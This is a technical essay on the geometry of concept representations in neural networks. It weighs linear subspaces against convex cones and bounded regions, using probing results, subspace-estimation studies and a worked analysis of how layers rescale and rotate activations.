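One such reason is that an activation has to represent many concepts at once, and later layers take weighted sums of its entries. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes the linear solution, in which the activation is the sum of one vector for each concept present, as in the example of "cat" and "happy".

Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations. A network that represents each combination as a sum of concept vectors needs only twenty vectors, whereas one with a separate, unrelated region for each combination would have to learn every region. With sums, the same probe for a concept also works in every combination, including those that never occurred in training.

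If a code is not additive, a weighted sum may not be able to separate the values of a feature. For example, if red squares are at (0, 0), red circles at (1, 1), blue squares at (1, 0) and blue circles at (0, 1), the two red points have the same midpoint as the two blue points, (0.5, 0.5), so no weighted sum with a cut-off can separate red from blue. A network that has to pass colour to a linear read-out needs to arrange the points differently.

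A sum of vectors can even represent more concepts than the space has dimensions. For example, three concepts can be represented by three vectors of length 1 in the plane, 120° apart, with each vector also serving as the probe for its concept. If one concept is present, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5. If two are present, each of them reads 0.5 and the absent one reads −1. A cut-off at 0.25 gives the right answer in both cases. With all three present, however, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero, so the code works only if few concepts occur together.

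Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, apply this reasoning to the final read-out. A model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and activations of about 4,000 entries cannot give every token its own perpendicular direction. They argue that the best solution builds the read-out vector of each token t from shared feature directions,

w_t = Σ_f α_{t,f} d_f,

so that "cat" and "dog" both include a direction for mammals. The linear read-out is a fact about the architecture. The argument also needs two facts about the data, namely that each context involves few features and that many tokens have features in common. Its proof compares the shared scheme only with one that gives each token a separate direction, so it does not rule out other schemes.

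The argument also allows activations to be bounded. If the amount of each concept ranges from 0 to 1, the possible activations form a Minkowski sum of line segments, which is bounded and convex.

### What training produces

Training provides another reason to expect linear codes. According to a theorem in *Complete or Sparse* (2026), a classifier with enough capacity and a linear read-out, trained to minimise cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification), recovers the variables behind its data up to linear mixing. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a related result that, under certain conditions, linear properties hold either in all models that produce the same output distribution or in none of them. Under those conditions, linearity does not depend on which of these models a training run produces.

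However, training need not align the directions perfectly. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) studied a small linear network with two binary concepts, shape and colour, in *How are linear representations learned?* They measured the displacement from circle to square for red objects and for blue objects, then computed α, the cosine of the angle between the two displacements. When α = 1, the shape displacements meet Park and colleagues' condition.

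Under symmetry assumptions about the data, Yang and colleagues found that training ends at

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

Here ν_x is the variation in the inputs that comes from the interaction of shape and colour, divided by the variation that comes from shape alone, and ν_y is the same ratio for the outputs the network has to produce. If ν_x = 0.25 and ν_y = 0.04, α ends at about 0.82. α reaches 1 only if one of the ratios is zero, as ν_y is when the network has to report shape and colour separately.

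Yang and colleagues trained a deep convolutional network on pictures of three-dimensional shapes. Its alignment did not rise steadily, and it levelled off well below 1. They also proved that common nonlinear functions reduce the alignment of displacements, and found evidence of this in the vision model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4. The training data matter in language models too. Lee and colleagues report that Merullo and colleagues found linear representations for relations whose terms often occur together, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones such as company and chief executive.

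### The invariant subspace theorem

Saurez and colleagues go further and argue that the architecture of transformers makes linear structure necessary. Their theorem starts from four architectural assumptions:

- Each layer adds its output to a running total.
- The final read-out, and the matrices through which attention passes on values, act on this total as linear maps.
- All token positions share the same weights.
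- The last step computes each token's score as a weighted sum.

(Layer normalisation is missing from this list, but a separate proposition covers it.)

The theorem applies only to features that Saurez and colleagues call communicable, which adds two premises about the feature and the inputs. At least two contexts must share a value of the feature. There must also be a weighted sum φ of the outputs of some linear map W that depends only on the feature's value. If h(c) is the activation in context c and f(c) is the value of the feature there, this means

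φ·Wh(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c.

The function g assigns a number to each value. (The definition as written allows g to be constant, but it has to distinguish the values for the premise to mean anything.)

The proof combines φ and W into one vector w = Wᵀφ, so that w·h(c) = g(f(c)). If two contexts have the same feature value, their activations have the same dot product with w and can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. Saurez and colleagues then split each activation into a part that determines this dot product and a part perpendicular to w. The first parts span a subspace that, according to the theorem, contains everything relevant to the feature in every context.

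The premise already contains much of this conclusion. If a fixed weighted sum reads out the feature, all examples with value y lie on the hyperplane w·h = g(y), an affine subspace of the kind Rajendran and colleagues define. The split is also not unique, contrary to the proof. With w = (1, 0), the activation (3, 5) equals both (3, 0) + (0, 5) and (3, 2) + (0, 3), and both splits meet the stated conditions. Requiring the first part to lie along w makes the split unique, and the invariant subspace is then the line through w. But this would be true even if the examples on each hyperplane filled only a small disc. The theorem identifies the direction that a linear readout uses, but it does not prove that a network must make a concept linearly readable or that the concept has no edge.

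An experiment by Saurez and colleagues bears on whether linear readers encourage linear codes. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with an MLP in place of its linear read-out. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems. A linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%, where chance is roughly 1%. In some training runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded as well. Evidently, a network with a nonlinear reader doesn't need a code that a linear probe reads well. Ordinary transformers have nonlinear readers at every layer, because their MLPs also read the activations. Saurez and colleagues also acknowledge that features which steer attention may not follow their theorem.

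They have better evidence that directions carry over between contexts. They took the direction of a class name such as "France" and used it, with no further training, to classify descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". The best attention head in LLaMA3-8B correctly classified 84% of descriptions across six animal classes, 83% across five country classes and 52% across six emotions. In GPT-2 Small, a much older and smaller model, the best head reached only 25% on animals, where guessing would give 17%. A typical head in either model would do worse.

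### Estimating a concept's subspace

If a concept is represented in a subspace, researchers should be able to find that subspace, and removing it should remove the concept. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, propose four measures for testing this. Retention is how accurately a probe can read the concept from the subspace, and leakage is how accurately a probe can read it from what remains after the subspace is removed. Purity is the error rate in reading a different concept from the subspace, and interference is the error rate in reading that other concept after the removal. A good subspace has high retention and purity, and low leakage and interference.

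Naowarat and colleagues compared five ways of estimating the subspace from labelled activations.

| Method | How it chooses the subspace |
|---|---|
| Multinomial logistic regression | Takes the weight vectors of a linear classifier |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Takes directions in which classes differ most relative to the spread within each class |
| Centroid principal component analysis | Takes the space spanned by the class averages |
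| Covariance | Takes directions in which activations vary together with the labels |
| LEACE | Does the same after rescaling the activations to have equal spread in all directions |

Naowarat and colleagues first used BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, on short biographies labelled with two genders and 28 professions. Logistic regression and LEACE each found a subspace from which a probe could read gender as accurately as from the full activation. After the logistic-regression subspace was removed, a new probe could still read much of the gender information, but removing the LEACE subspace left almost none. Two different subspaces can therefore each carry the whole concept, and conclusions about the shape of one may not apply to the other.

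The second model was HuBERT, which learns from recorded speech. Naowarat and colleagues looked for subspaces for 39 phonemes and for the identity of 40 speakers, then tested them on 40 other speakers. The best methods found phoneme subspaces that held most of the phoneme information and were largely separate from speaker identity. The speaker subspaces performed poorly on new voices, although the same method worked almost perfectly when fitted to the test speakers. Using 1,172 speakers to estimate a 40-dimensional subspace helped only a little. Using up to 700 dimensions helped more but brought in phoneme information. LEACE also leaked on unseen data, despite its guarantee of zero leakage on the data used to fit it.

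Phonemes therefore come close to having a compact subspace, but speaker identity does not. Each method can return only a linear subspace, so neither result shows whether the activations for a given phoneme or speaker fill a bounded region within that subspace.

### Directions that differ between kinds of image

A concept may also have a different direction in each setting. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) asked whether the step from two to three is the same for handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. They call each kind of image a regime. Within a regime, they paired each image of a two with a similar image of a three and averaged the differences to get a direction. They measured how well this direction matched other differences in the same regime and in the others, using random pairs as a baseline.

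Across 46 vision models and ten concepts, the match beat the baseline in 99.1% of tests within a regime but only 52.2% between regimes. The between-regime rate varied widely by concept, from 99.3% for dog to horse down to 18.3% for dry to wet. Sonthalia and colleagues use the term "fragmented linearity" for strong directions within regimes that are not shared between them.

The results also differ between models. For a vision transformer trained on labelled images, the average cosine for the step from two to three was 0.45 to 0.59 within regimes. Between regimes, 8 of 12 comparisons were indistinguishable from the baseline. In CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, all 12 of these comparisons were above the baseline, but the cosines were only 0.08 to 0.29. Even the highest corresponds to an angle of about 73°, so the directions are far from parallel. Noise probably explains part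 of this departure from parallel, because the pairs are approximate and two photographs seldom differ in only one respect.

How much accuracy a probe loses depends on the alignment α. Yang and colleagues derive an approximate error for a probe trained on red objects and tested on blue ones, with the cut-off moved to the midpoint between the blue classes. When the distance between the blue classes is four times their spread along the probe, the error is about 2% at α = 1, 16% at α = 0.5 and 42% at α = 0.1.

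Fragmentation is evidence against a single universal direction for "one more", but a larger subspace can still contain all the regime-specific directions. If the step from two to three is (1, 0) for digits and (0, 1) for fingers, both steps lie in a plane. The sum of the two coordinates rises by 1 in each case, so a single linear probe can read the number in both regimes, provided it gives the same value for both kinds of two. However, no single displacement would turn twos into threes in both regimes. Adding dimensions keeps the subspace hypothesis consistent with fragmentation but weakens it, because a subspace with enough dimensions can contain any finite set of directions.

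The findings do not support a single convex region either. A convex region for "three" would have to include every point between the digit threes and the finger threes, and Sonthalia and colleagues did not test whether those points also represent three. They found that, for all ten concepts, models with stronger directions within regimes tended to have directions that were better aligned across regimes. This fits a gradual move towards shared directions, though they do not claim a causal link between strength and alignment.

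### What a successful linear probe leaves open

A concept is linearly decodable if a weighted sum of activations can recover it. Researchers often use linear decodability as a proxy for what the next layer can read. *Use and usability* (2026), a review of ideas of representation across several sciences, warns that this test may be too strict for neural systems, because single neurons can compute nonlinear functions. It may also be too lenient, because connections are typically sparse and a real neuron cannot weigh its inputs in every way a probe can. A probe may therefore miss information that the network uses or find information that it never uses.

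Nor does a probe show what happens beyond the data. Suppose that x is the amount of red in an activation, and that all ordinary inputs have x between 0 and 1. Write r(x) for the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. An MLP can compute

r(x) − 2r(x − 1) + r(x − 2).

Between 0 and 1 the MLP's response equals x, so a linear probe predicts it perfectly on every ordinary input. The response falls to 0.5 at x = 1.5 and is zero from x = 2 onwards. For this MLP, red therefore has an outer limit that no probe trained on ordinary inputs could detect.

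## The argument from scaling, step by step

Even where probes cannot detect whether a concept has an outer limit, reasoning about the maps that carry activations through the network might rule one out. If these maps mainly make vectors longer, they push points out of any bounded region, whereas a subspace has no boundary for the points to cross. Spelled out, this argument from scaling has four premises:

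1. From one layer to the next, the network acts on activations roughly as multiplication by a single number c greater than 1.
2. A concept is one fixed set K of points, and the map sends every point of K to a point of K. In other words, K is an invariant set.
3. No bounded set is invariant under such a map, apart from the set that contains only the origin.
4. Every linear subspace is invariant under such a map.

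The argument is meant to show that concepts are linear subspaces, not bounded convex regions. One premise is that layers mainly rescale activations, which is an empirical question. Another is that a concept has to stay the same set of points, which depends on what "same concept" means. The statements about bounded sets and subspaces are theorems if the map is an exact rescaling. Even then, the conclusion doesn't follow, because sets other than subspaces may also be invariant.

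No published work appears to state the whole argument. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) made an early, related argument in *Interpreting neural networks through the polytope lens*, a post about polytopes, the flat-sided regions into which simple nonlinear functions divide activation space. Rescaling a layer's activations in a fully linear network only rescales the output scores, so the predicted class stays the same, but in a nonlinear network rescaling can switch later neurons on or off, which changes the direction of later activations. Black and colleagues count this against the view that features are directions, since on that view rescaling should change only a feature's intensity. In a comment on the post, Neel Nanda suggested that layer normalisation should instead favour directions over polytopes.

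### Convexity alone causes no conflict

Linear maps do not damage convexity. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* includes the standard proof. Let f(x) = Ax + b, and take two points f(p) and f(q) in the image of a convex set. Any point on the segment between them has the form

θf(p) + (1 − θ)f(q) = A(θp + (1 − θ)q) + b,

which is the image of a point on the segment from p to q. That point belongs to the original set, so the whole segment belongs to the image. The theorem assumes that A is invertible, although the proof never uses this. Invertibility matters for the interior, since a map that drops one coordinate flattens a disc into a segment. A matrix can lengthen vectors by at most some fixed factor, so the image of a bounded set is also bounded. An invertible linear map therefore sends every convex body to a convex body.

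The disc of radius 1 centred at (3, 0) is bounded and convex. Doubling every point gives the disc of radius 2 centred at (6, 0), which is also bounded and convex. The first disc runs from 2 to 4 along the horizontal axis and the second from 4 to 8, so they touch only at (4, 0). The only point that stays in the first disc after doubling is (2, 0), which moves to (4, 0). A second doubling gives a disc that runs from 8 to 16 and shares no points with the original.

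The conflict comes entirely from the premise that the concept stays the same set at every layer. If "red" always means lying in the first disc, nearly every red activation stops being red after one step. There is no conflict if the red region is the first disc at one layer and the second disc at the next.

### Growth and contraction

Let cK be the set of all points cx with x in K. Suppose that K is bounded, that c is greater than 1, and that cK lies inside K. If K contained a point x other than the origin, it would also contain cx, c²x, c³x, and so on. The lengths of these points grow without limit, which contradicts the assumption that K is bounded, so K contains no point other than the origin. The proof doesn't use convexity, so it also applies to crescents and finite sets of points.

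If K is also closed, applying the map once is enough to show that K is not invariant. K then has a point farthest from the origin, at distance R, and the map sends that point to distance cR, farther out than any point of K.

The theorem does not rule out a bounded region that holds every activation a network produces, because a network has finitely many layers. With c = 1.1 and 32 layers, lengths grow by a factor of about 21, so examples that start in the disc at (3, 0) end in a disc of radius about 21 centred near (63, 0). At every layer in between, they lie in the convex hull of these two discs. This hull is not invariant, because a 33rd layer would push some examples out of it, but it contains all their activations in the 32-layer network.

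Contraction works differently. If c is between 0 and 1, then

cx = c·x + (1 − c)·0,

so cx lies on the segment from the origin to x. Every convex set that contains the origin is therefore invariant, whether or not it is bounded. For closed sets, containing the origin is also necessary, because x, cx, c²x, … approach it. For example, halving moves the disc at (3, 0) to one of radius 0.5 at (1.5, 0), and only the point (2, 0) belongs to both. A disc of radius 4 around the origin passes the test.

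A contracting network would thus be compatible with bounded concepts, as long as they all contain the origin and therefore overlap there. Contraction also fits Warglien and Gärdenfors's fixed-point argument, which requires a map from a bounded region into itself. Linear subspaces are also invariant under contraction, so a contracting network would not be evidence for one view over the other.

### Maps that only roughly rescale

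Real layers would not multiply every activation by exactly the same number. Write the map as A = cI + E, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and E is the deviation from exact scaling. Suppose that E has norm at most e, meaning that Ex is never longer than e times the length of x. Then

‖Ax‖ ≥ ‖cx‖ − ‖Ex‖ ≥ (c − e)‖x‖.

If c − e is greater than 1, every nonzero vector grows by at least that factor at each step, so the proof against bounded sets still works. With c = 2 and e = 0.1, each step multiplies lengths by at least 1.9.

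Subspaces, however, are no longer exactly invariant. If x is in a linear subspace S, so is cx, and only Ex can carry Ax out of S. The distance from Ax to S is therefore at most e‖x‖, while the length of Ax is at least (c − e)‖x‖. The sine of the angle between Ax and S is at most the ratio of the two,

e/(c − e).

For c = 2 and e = 0.1 this is about 0.053, an angle of about 3°. (A slightly finer argument gives the bound e/c, or about 2.9°.)

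Small tilts can add up. The matrix with rows (2, −0.1) and (0.1, 2) turns every vector in the plane by 2.9° and almost exactly doubles its length. After 10 steps the horizontal axis has turned by 29°, and after 31 steps by 89°. The total would be smaller if the layers tilted the line in unrelated directions. In a space of thousands of dimensions, 31 such tilts of 2.9° would typically add up to about 16°.

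The argument favours subspaces after such tilts only if a slightly tilted subspace counts as the same concept, and whether it does depends on how one measures the change. In the example, ten steps move the point (1, 0) to a distance of about 1,037 from the origin. The point is then almost 500 from the horizontal axis, which is far in terms of distance, but its angle to the axis is 29°.

But bounded regions also do well when measured by angle. Seen from the origin, the disc at (3, 0) covers the directions within 19.5° of the horizontal axis, and exact doubling leaves this range unchanged. *Information Processing by Neuron Populations in the Central Nervous System* (2023), a theory of how groups of neurons might compute with convex cones, compares two cones by the largest angle between a direction in either cone and the other cone. By this measure, one step of the example matrix moves the disc's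 range of directions by 2.9°, exactly as much as it moves the horizontal axis. But comparing by angle ignores length, so it assumes that length does not matter to the concept, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

### From unbounded sets to subspaces

Even exact growth allows many unbounded sets that are not subspaces. On the number line, doubling maps the numbers at or above 1 to the numbers at or above 2, which all belong to the original set. Similarly, the half-space w·x ≥ 1 is invariant under growth, because multiplying x by c > 1 also multiplies w·x by c, which keeps it at or above 1. A rule that classifies an activation as red whenever a linear probe's output is at least 1 is therefore compatible with growth.

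The smallest set that contains the disc at (3, 0) and is invariant under every c ≥ 1 is the union of all the disc's enlargements. This union is a convex wedge that opens to the right, with the near edge of the disc in place of a tip.

Shrinking rules these sets out, since halving a point with a reading of 1 gives a reading of 0.5. A convex set that still contains each of its points after scaling by any positive factor is a convex cone. For the disc, this cone is the full wedge with its tip at the origin, extending 19.5° on either side of the horizontal axis.

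Some researchers' own formulations also lead to cones. Replying to a comment, Black and colleagues wrote that if the boundaries of all polytopes pass through the origin, the polytopes are unbounded and "will essentially be directions". Strictly, they are convex cones, which may be very wide. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, Chris Olah describes a linear representation as one in which features combine by addition and scaling a feature changes its intensity. A feature may have many values, each represented by a point. Scaling turns each point into a ray, so a change of meaning has to be a change of angle. The rays for different values together need not form a convex set.

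The step from cones to linear subspaces also requires closure under sign reversal. Closure under multiplication by positive numbers does not imply this, but for a convex set, closure under multiplication by −2 does. If such a set contains x, it also contains −2x, 4x, −8x and so on, and therefore the whole line through x and the origin, which makes it a linear subspace. The argument fails without convexity. For example, the union of the two coordinate axes in the plane is closed under multiplication by any number, but it is not a subspace because it does not contain the midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 1).

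Sign reversal is plausible for some concept variables, such as gender, but doubtful for values, such as red. Reversing the displacement from masculine to feminine gives the displacement from feminine to masculine, which also belongs to the gender variable. It is much less clear why reversing a red activation should give another red activation. Even Park and colleagues' formal definition of a linear representation requires only that displacements be positive multiples of a common vector, a condition that Yang and colleagues call "cone-linearity".

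Adding sign reversal may also make the concept useless. According to *Information Processing by Neuron Populations in the Central Nervous System*, the smallest linear subspace that contains a convex cone C is C + (−C), the set of all differences between its points. The wedge around the disc contains (3, 1) and (3, 0), so the subspace contains their difference, (0, 1). Together, (0, 1) and (3, 0) span the plane. Suppose red is the disc at (3, 0) and blue is a disc of the same size at (0, 3). Their wedges are separate, but both span the whole plane, so the subspaces cannot distinguish red from blue.

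A measure called statistical dimension shows how much larger the span can be. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) defines it for a closed convex cone C as

δ(C) = E‖Π_C(t)‖²,

where t is a random vector with independent standard normal entries, Π_C(t) is the point of C nearest to t, and E is the average over t. For a linear subspace, δ equals the ordinary dimension. For the wedge around the disc it is about 0.72, compared with 2 for the plane. In 4,000 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 centred 3 units from the origin produces a cone with a statistical dimension of about 444, while its span has all 4,000 dimensions. A region with an interior in the full space always spans that space, so a subspace can only single out a concept that was flat to begin with.

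### Shifts, unequal stretching and rotations

The argument also counts against affine subspaces, which researchers in the linear tradition use. Appapogu and colleagues focus on them because they are the most general linear shape that fits all the concepts in their experiments. Doubling moves any affine subspace that does not contain the origin. For example, it sends every point (1, t) on the vertical line through (1, 0) to (2, 2t), which lies on a different vertical line.

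A bias can prevent this. The map x ↦ cx + b, with c different from 1, leaves one point fixed,

p = b/(1 − c),

and can be written as p + c(x − p). This is scaling with p as its centre in place of the origin. Any affine subspace through p is invariant, because the map only stretches it along itself. With c = 2 and b = (−1, 0), the centre is (1, 0), and (1, t) goes to (1, 2t), which is on the same vertical line.

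The same bias cannot keep the subspaces for every value of a variable in place. In Rajendran and colleagues' account, the activations with redness 4 and those with redness 5 form parallel affine subspaces that never meet. The centre p lies in at most one of them, so the map moves at least one of them. Anthropic's notes also allow a bias to shift the zero point, but all features share that zero point. With the shift, linear subspaces that do not contain p are no longer invariant. The bias also does little to keep bounded regions invariant. With c = 2 and b = (−3, 0), the disc centred at (3, 0) keeps its centre, but its radius still doubles.

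Unequal stretching causes problems for subspaces even without a bias. The map diag(2, 1) doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. It sends (1, 1) to (2, 1), tilting the diagonal line from 45° to about 27°. The two axes are the only lines through the origin that it leaves in place. It fixes every point on the vertical axis, so a bounded concept such as the segment from (0, 1) to (0, 3) is invariant. The theorem about approximate scaling doesn't apply here because the map, written as 1.5I + E, has c = 1.5 and e = 0.5, so c − e is exactly 1.

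A rotation can preserve bounded regions without preserving any line through the origin. For example, a quarter turn of the plane moves every such line but leaves a disc centred on the origin unchanged. The table below lists the closed convex sets that are invariant under each of six maps of the plane.

| Map | Bounded sets | Linear subspaces | Examples of other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication by 2 | Only the origin | All | Closed convex cones; half-spaces w·x ≥ t with t ≥ 0 |
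| Multiplication by 0.5 | Those that contain the origin | All | Closed convex cones; half-spaces w·x ≤ t with t ≥ 0 |
| Multiplication by −2 | Only the origin | All | None |
| Doubling centred at (1, 0) | Only the point (1, 0) | The horizontal axis and the plane | The vertical line through (1, 0) |
| diag(2, 1) | Those on the vertical axis | The origin, both axes and the plane | The quadrant x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 |
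| Quarter turn about the origin | Those with fourfold symmetry, such as discs centred at the origin | The origin and the plane | None |

Each layer of a network has its own map. If every map is an exact rescaling, every linear subspace is invariant under all of them. Otherwise the maps may share almost no invariant subspaces, because two matrices chosen at random almost never have one in common other than the origin and the whole space. A concept could then occupy the same subspace throughout the network only if the layers had learned to preserve that subspace.

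### A region that moves with the map

A defender of bounded regions can reply that the map A transforms the region too. If red is the set K at one layer, it is the set AK at the next. If K is a convex body and A is invertible, AK is also a convex body, so on this view growth creates no contradiction. The disagreement is then about when sets at two layers represent the same concept.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* provides a way to state this precisely. According to Yao and colleagues, a claim about a representation has to specify four things:

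- a group G of transformations that count as changes of description only;
- the kind of object that represents the feature;
- the procedure F that produces this object from the activations;
- the property P that the claim attributes to the object.

If φ is the representation, g is a transformation in G and m is an object, they require

F(g·φ) = g·F(φ) and P(g·m) = P(m).

The object must change along with the description, while the claim about it must stay true or stay false. Suppose the object is the convex hull of all red activations. Doubling every activation doubles the hull, as the first condition requires, and the hull is still bounded, as the second requires. The scaling argument would instead require the object itself to stay the same (g·m = m), which the framework does not require.

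Yao and colleagues consider three groups, each contained in the next. Isometries, which include rotations and shifts, preserve distances. Similarities also allow uniform rescaling and still preserve angles. Affine transformations also allow unequal stretching, and preserve straight lines and the dimensions of subspaces but not angles or distances. For the disc at (3, 0), having radius 1 counts as a property only under isometries, and being round counts as one only under isometries and similarities. Being bounded and convex is a property under all three.

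All three groups also include shifts, which can turn a linear subspace into an affine one that misses the origin. The claim that a concept is a linear subspace is therefore not valid under any of them unless one excludes shifts. Yao and colleagues judge a claim's strength by the largest group under which it remains valid. By this standard, the claim that a concept is a bounded convex region is stronger than the linear subspace claim, so the choice of group does not help the scaling argument.

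Defining a feature as a line can support the argument from scaling, but only by assuming its conclusion. Yao and colleagues define a one-dimensional feature as a line through the origin, so v, 2v and −v all represent the same feature. Their main example shows that researchers do not always want this definition. Arditi and colleagues computed a vector for a language model's tendency to refuse requests and used it in two ways. They added the vector to activations, where its length matters, so v and 2v have different effects. They also removed each activation's component along the vector, which depends only on the vector's line, so v and 2v have the same effect.

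A layer's map also differs from a change of description because it connects activations at two places in the network. Yao and colleagues point out that comparing directions from two layers requires an explicit map between the layers, even when the directions have the same number of entries. The scaling argument uses the identity map, comparing K with the same coordinates at the next layer. The defender uses the layer's own map A. *Information Processing by Neuron Populations in the Central Nervous System* takes the second approach in a worked example, mapping an input cone X into the output space and comparing AX with the output cone there.

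The identity map is a natural choice for a transformer, because the running total keeps the same coordinates from layer to layer. But each layer has its own weights. If doubling moves the red disc from the range 2–4 to the range 4–8, a reader at the next layer can use cut-offs of 4 and 8. The region has to stay in place only if something forces later layers to use the same cut-offs.

The defender cannot choose the map freely either, because a quarter turn carries the red disc at (3, 0) onto the blue disc at (0, 3). Yao and colleagues cite a result by Kornblith and colleagues on this problem. Suppose there are no more inputs than entries in an activation, and the activations are linearly independent in each of two representations. Then no similarity measure that is unchanged by all invertible linear maps can distinguish the two representations. With a thousand such sentences and 4,000 entries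 per activation, some invertible matrix would carry the activations at one layer exactly onto those at another, even if the layers were unrelated. To say anything about the network, the defender must use the map that the network computes and check that later layers still treat the moved region as red.

In one part of a transformer, rescaling is only a change of description. An attention head computes scores from dot products q·k between query vectors and key vectors. Doubling the weights that produce the queries and halving those that produce the keys leaves every dot product, and therefore the model's output, unchanged. For example, q = (1, 2) and k = (3, 1) have a dot product of 5, and so do the rescaled vectors (2, 4) and (1.5, 0.5). The same rescaling shrinks a region of keys with radius 1 to radius 0.5.

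Yao and colleagues conclude that an exact radius in key space depends on the particular weights and is not a property of the function the model computes. They accept that the radius may be a fact about one trained network, but a researcher who wants to generalise has to show that it is stable across training runs. Boundedness doesn't depend on the weights in this way. Many models encode word order by rotating pairs of entries, and in these models each pair can also have its own scale factor. Changing these factors can tilt a line that crosses several pairs without changing what the model computes, so a fixed line in key space depends on the particular weights just as a fixed radius does.

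All of these changes apply one map to every activation, so doubling a single red activation while the others stay the same is not a change of description under any of the three groups. A better version of the scaling argument would start from this case. Suppose activations at one layer differ in length for reasons unrelated to colour, and the same weights have to recognise red in all of them. Letting the region move from layer to layer doesn't help, because all these activations are at the same layer.

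If the lengths vary by factors from 1 to 5, the red region must include both the disc at (3, 0) and the disc of radius 5 at (15, 0). If it is convex, it also includes everything between them. The region can be bounded, but its far edge then depends on how long activations become, not on anything about red. If the weights must detect red at every positive length, the region must contain the whole open wedge between the disc's extreme directions. This wedge is a convex cone, and scaling by positive factors alone does not make it a linear subspace.

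## Whether real networks scale activations and ignore the scale

How far the argument from scaling applies to real networks depends on whether their layers mainly rescale activations, and whether later layers can get information about concepts from an activation's length. In most transformers, activations get longer from layer to layer, but layers also add a lot of new content, and in one set of small models they rotate concept directions by large angles. For the few concepts researchers have tested, length alone carries almost no information, although changing it still affects a model's output.

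### How activations grow

In 2023, researchers measured activation lengths in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer language model. Lengths grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, nearly fivefold in total, although in some other models of that period they fell across some layers. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) and *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) report total growth for six models. The second paper compares five layers and leaves out the final layers.

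| Model | Growth in length | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.3× | *Intrinsic Structure* |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.5× | *Intrinsic Structure* |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 4.4× | *Intrinsic Structure* |
| GPT-J | 3.1× | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |
| Llama | 8.8× | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |
| Pythia | 3.7× | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |

*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) gives a much larger figure, a hundredfold increase in average length from 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at layer 31 of LLaMA-3.2-1B. But that model has only 16 layers, so either the model's name or the layer number must be wrong.

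Activations also don't grow by the same amount for every token. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), tokens' activations have comparable lengths until one particular layer, where the first token's activation suddenly becomes far larger than the rest and stays large, so no single factor c describes that layer.

Growth also depends on the network's design. If n modules each add a vector of the same length and these vectors are perpendicular, their sum is √n times as long as one of them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that cancels this growth by dividing the running total by √n, so the first module's contribution shrinks to a tenth of its original size by the hundredth module. This contraction of old content is compatible with bounded regions that contain the origin.

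An activation's length may carry information about its depth in the network. *LayerRoPE* (2026) finds that length and angle together encode this depth. But depth is the same for every input at a given layer, so encoding it cannot help a network distinguish red from blue.

### Growth without rescaling

A vector can get longer without being rescaled. If a layer adds an update u to an activation h, then

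‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2h·u + ‖u‖².

An update in the same direction as h only lengthens it. A perpendicular update lengthens it and also turns it. The average growth per layer that *Intrinsic Structure* reports for GPT-2 small, a factor of 1.111, could come from pure rescaling or from perpendicular updates that turn each activation by 26°. (*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* attributes growth to updates aligned with the activation, but the formula it then uses is the one for perpendicular updates.)

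*Intrinsic Structure* has what looks like more direct evidence of rescaling. It fits a linear law to the way activations change with depth, with the logarithm of the length among the measured quantities. The law's largest expanding eigenvalue, the factor by which it stretches one particular direction, comes close to the measured growth per layer:

| Model | Largest expanding eigenvalue | Measured growth per layer |
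|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.137 | 1.111 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.107 | 1.077 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.291 | 1.326 |

However, a law that expands one direction may shrink or rotate the others. The match is also hard to interpret, because when length grows by a constant factor, its logarithm rises by a constant amount, which a linear law would represent with an eigenvalue of 1.

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) measures how much of the change in activations between layers a rotation can explain. Oskin trained nine 12-layer transformers the size of GPT-2 small and analysed the five that trained successfully, computing for two spans of layers the rotation that brings the earlier activations as close as possible to the later ones.

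| | Layers 1–6 | Layers 8–11 |
|---|---|---|
| Change that the best rotation explains | 33% | 38% |
| Share of the later activation that is new content | 81% | 64% |
| Growth in length | 1.59× | 1.74× |

Adding content to an activation affects a concept differently from rescaling the activation. Suppose the first coordinate measures redness and a layer adds (0, 4) to the activation (3, 0). The result, (3, 4), is 1.67 times as long, and 64% of its squared length comes from the addition, roughly as in Oskin's later span. Its redness is still 3, so if red means a redness between 2 and 4, the point is still red. Multiplying the original activation by 1.67 would instead have raised its redness to 5, outside that range.

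Concept directions behave differently from whole activations. In Oskin's models, they turned together by about 29° from each layer to the next, keeping the angles between them nearly unchanged. A single rotation, fitted to about 250,000 activations without using concepts, predicted the new concept directions with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. Assuming that the directions had not moved gave 0.76. Pure rescaling by a positive number doesn't change any direction, so it could do little better than 0.76.

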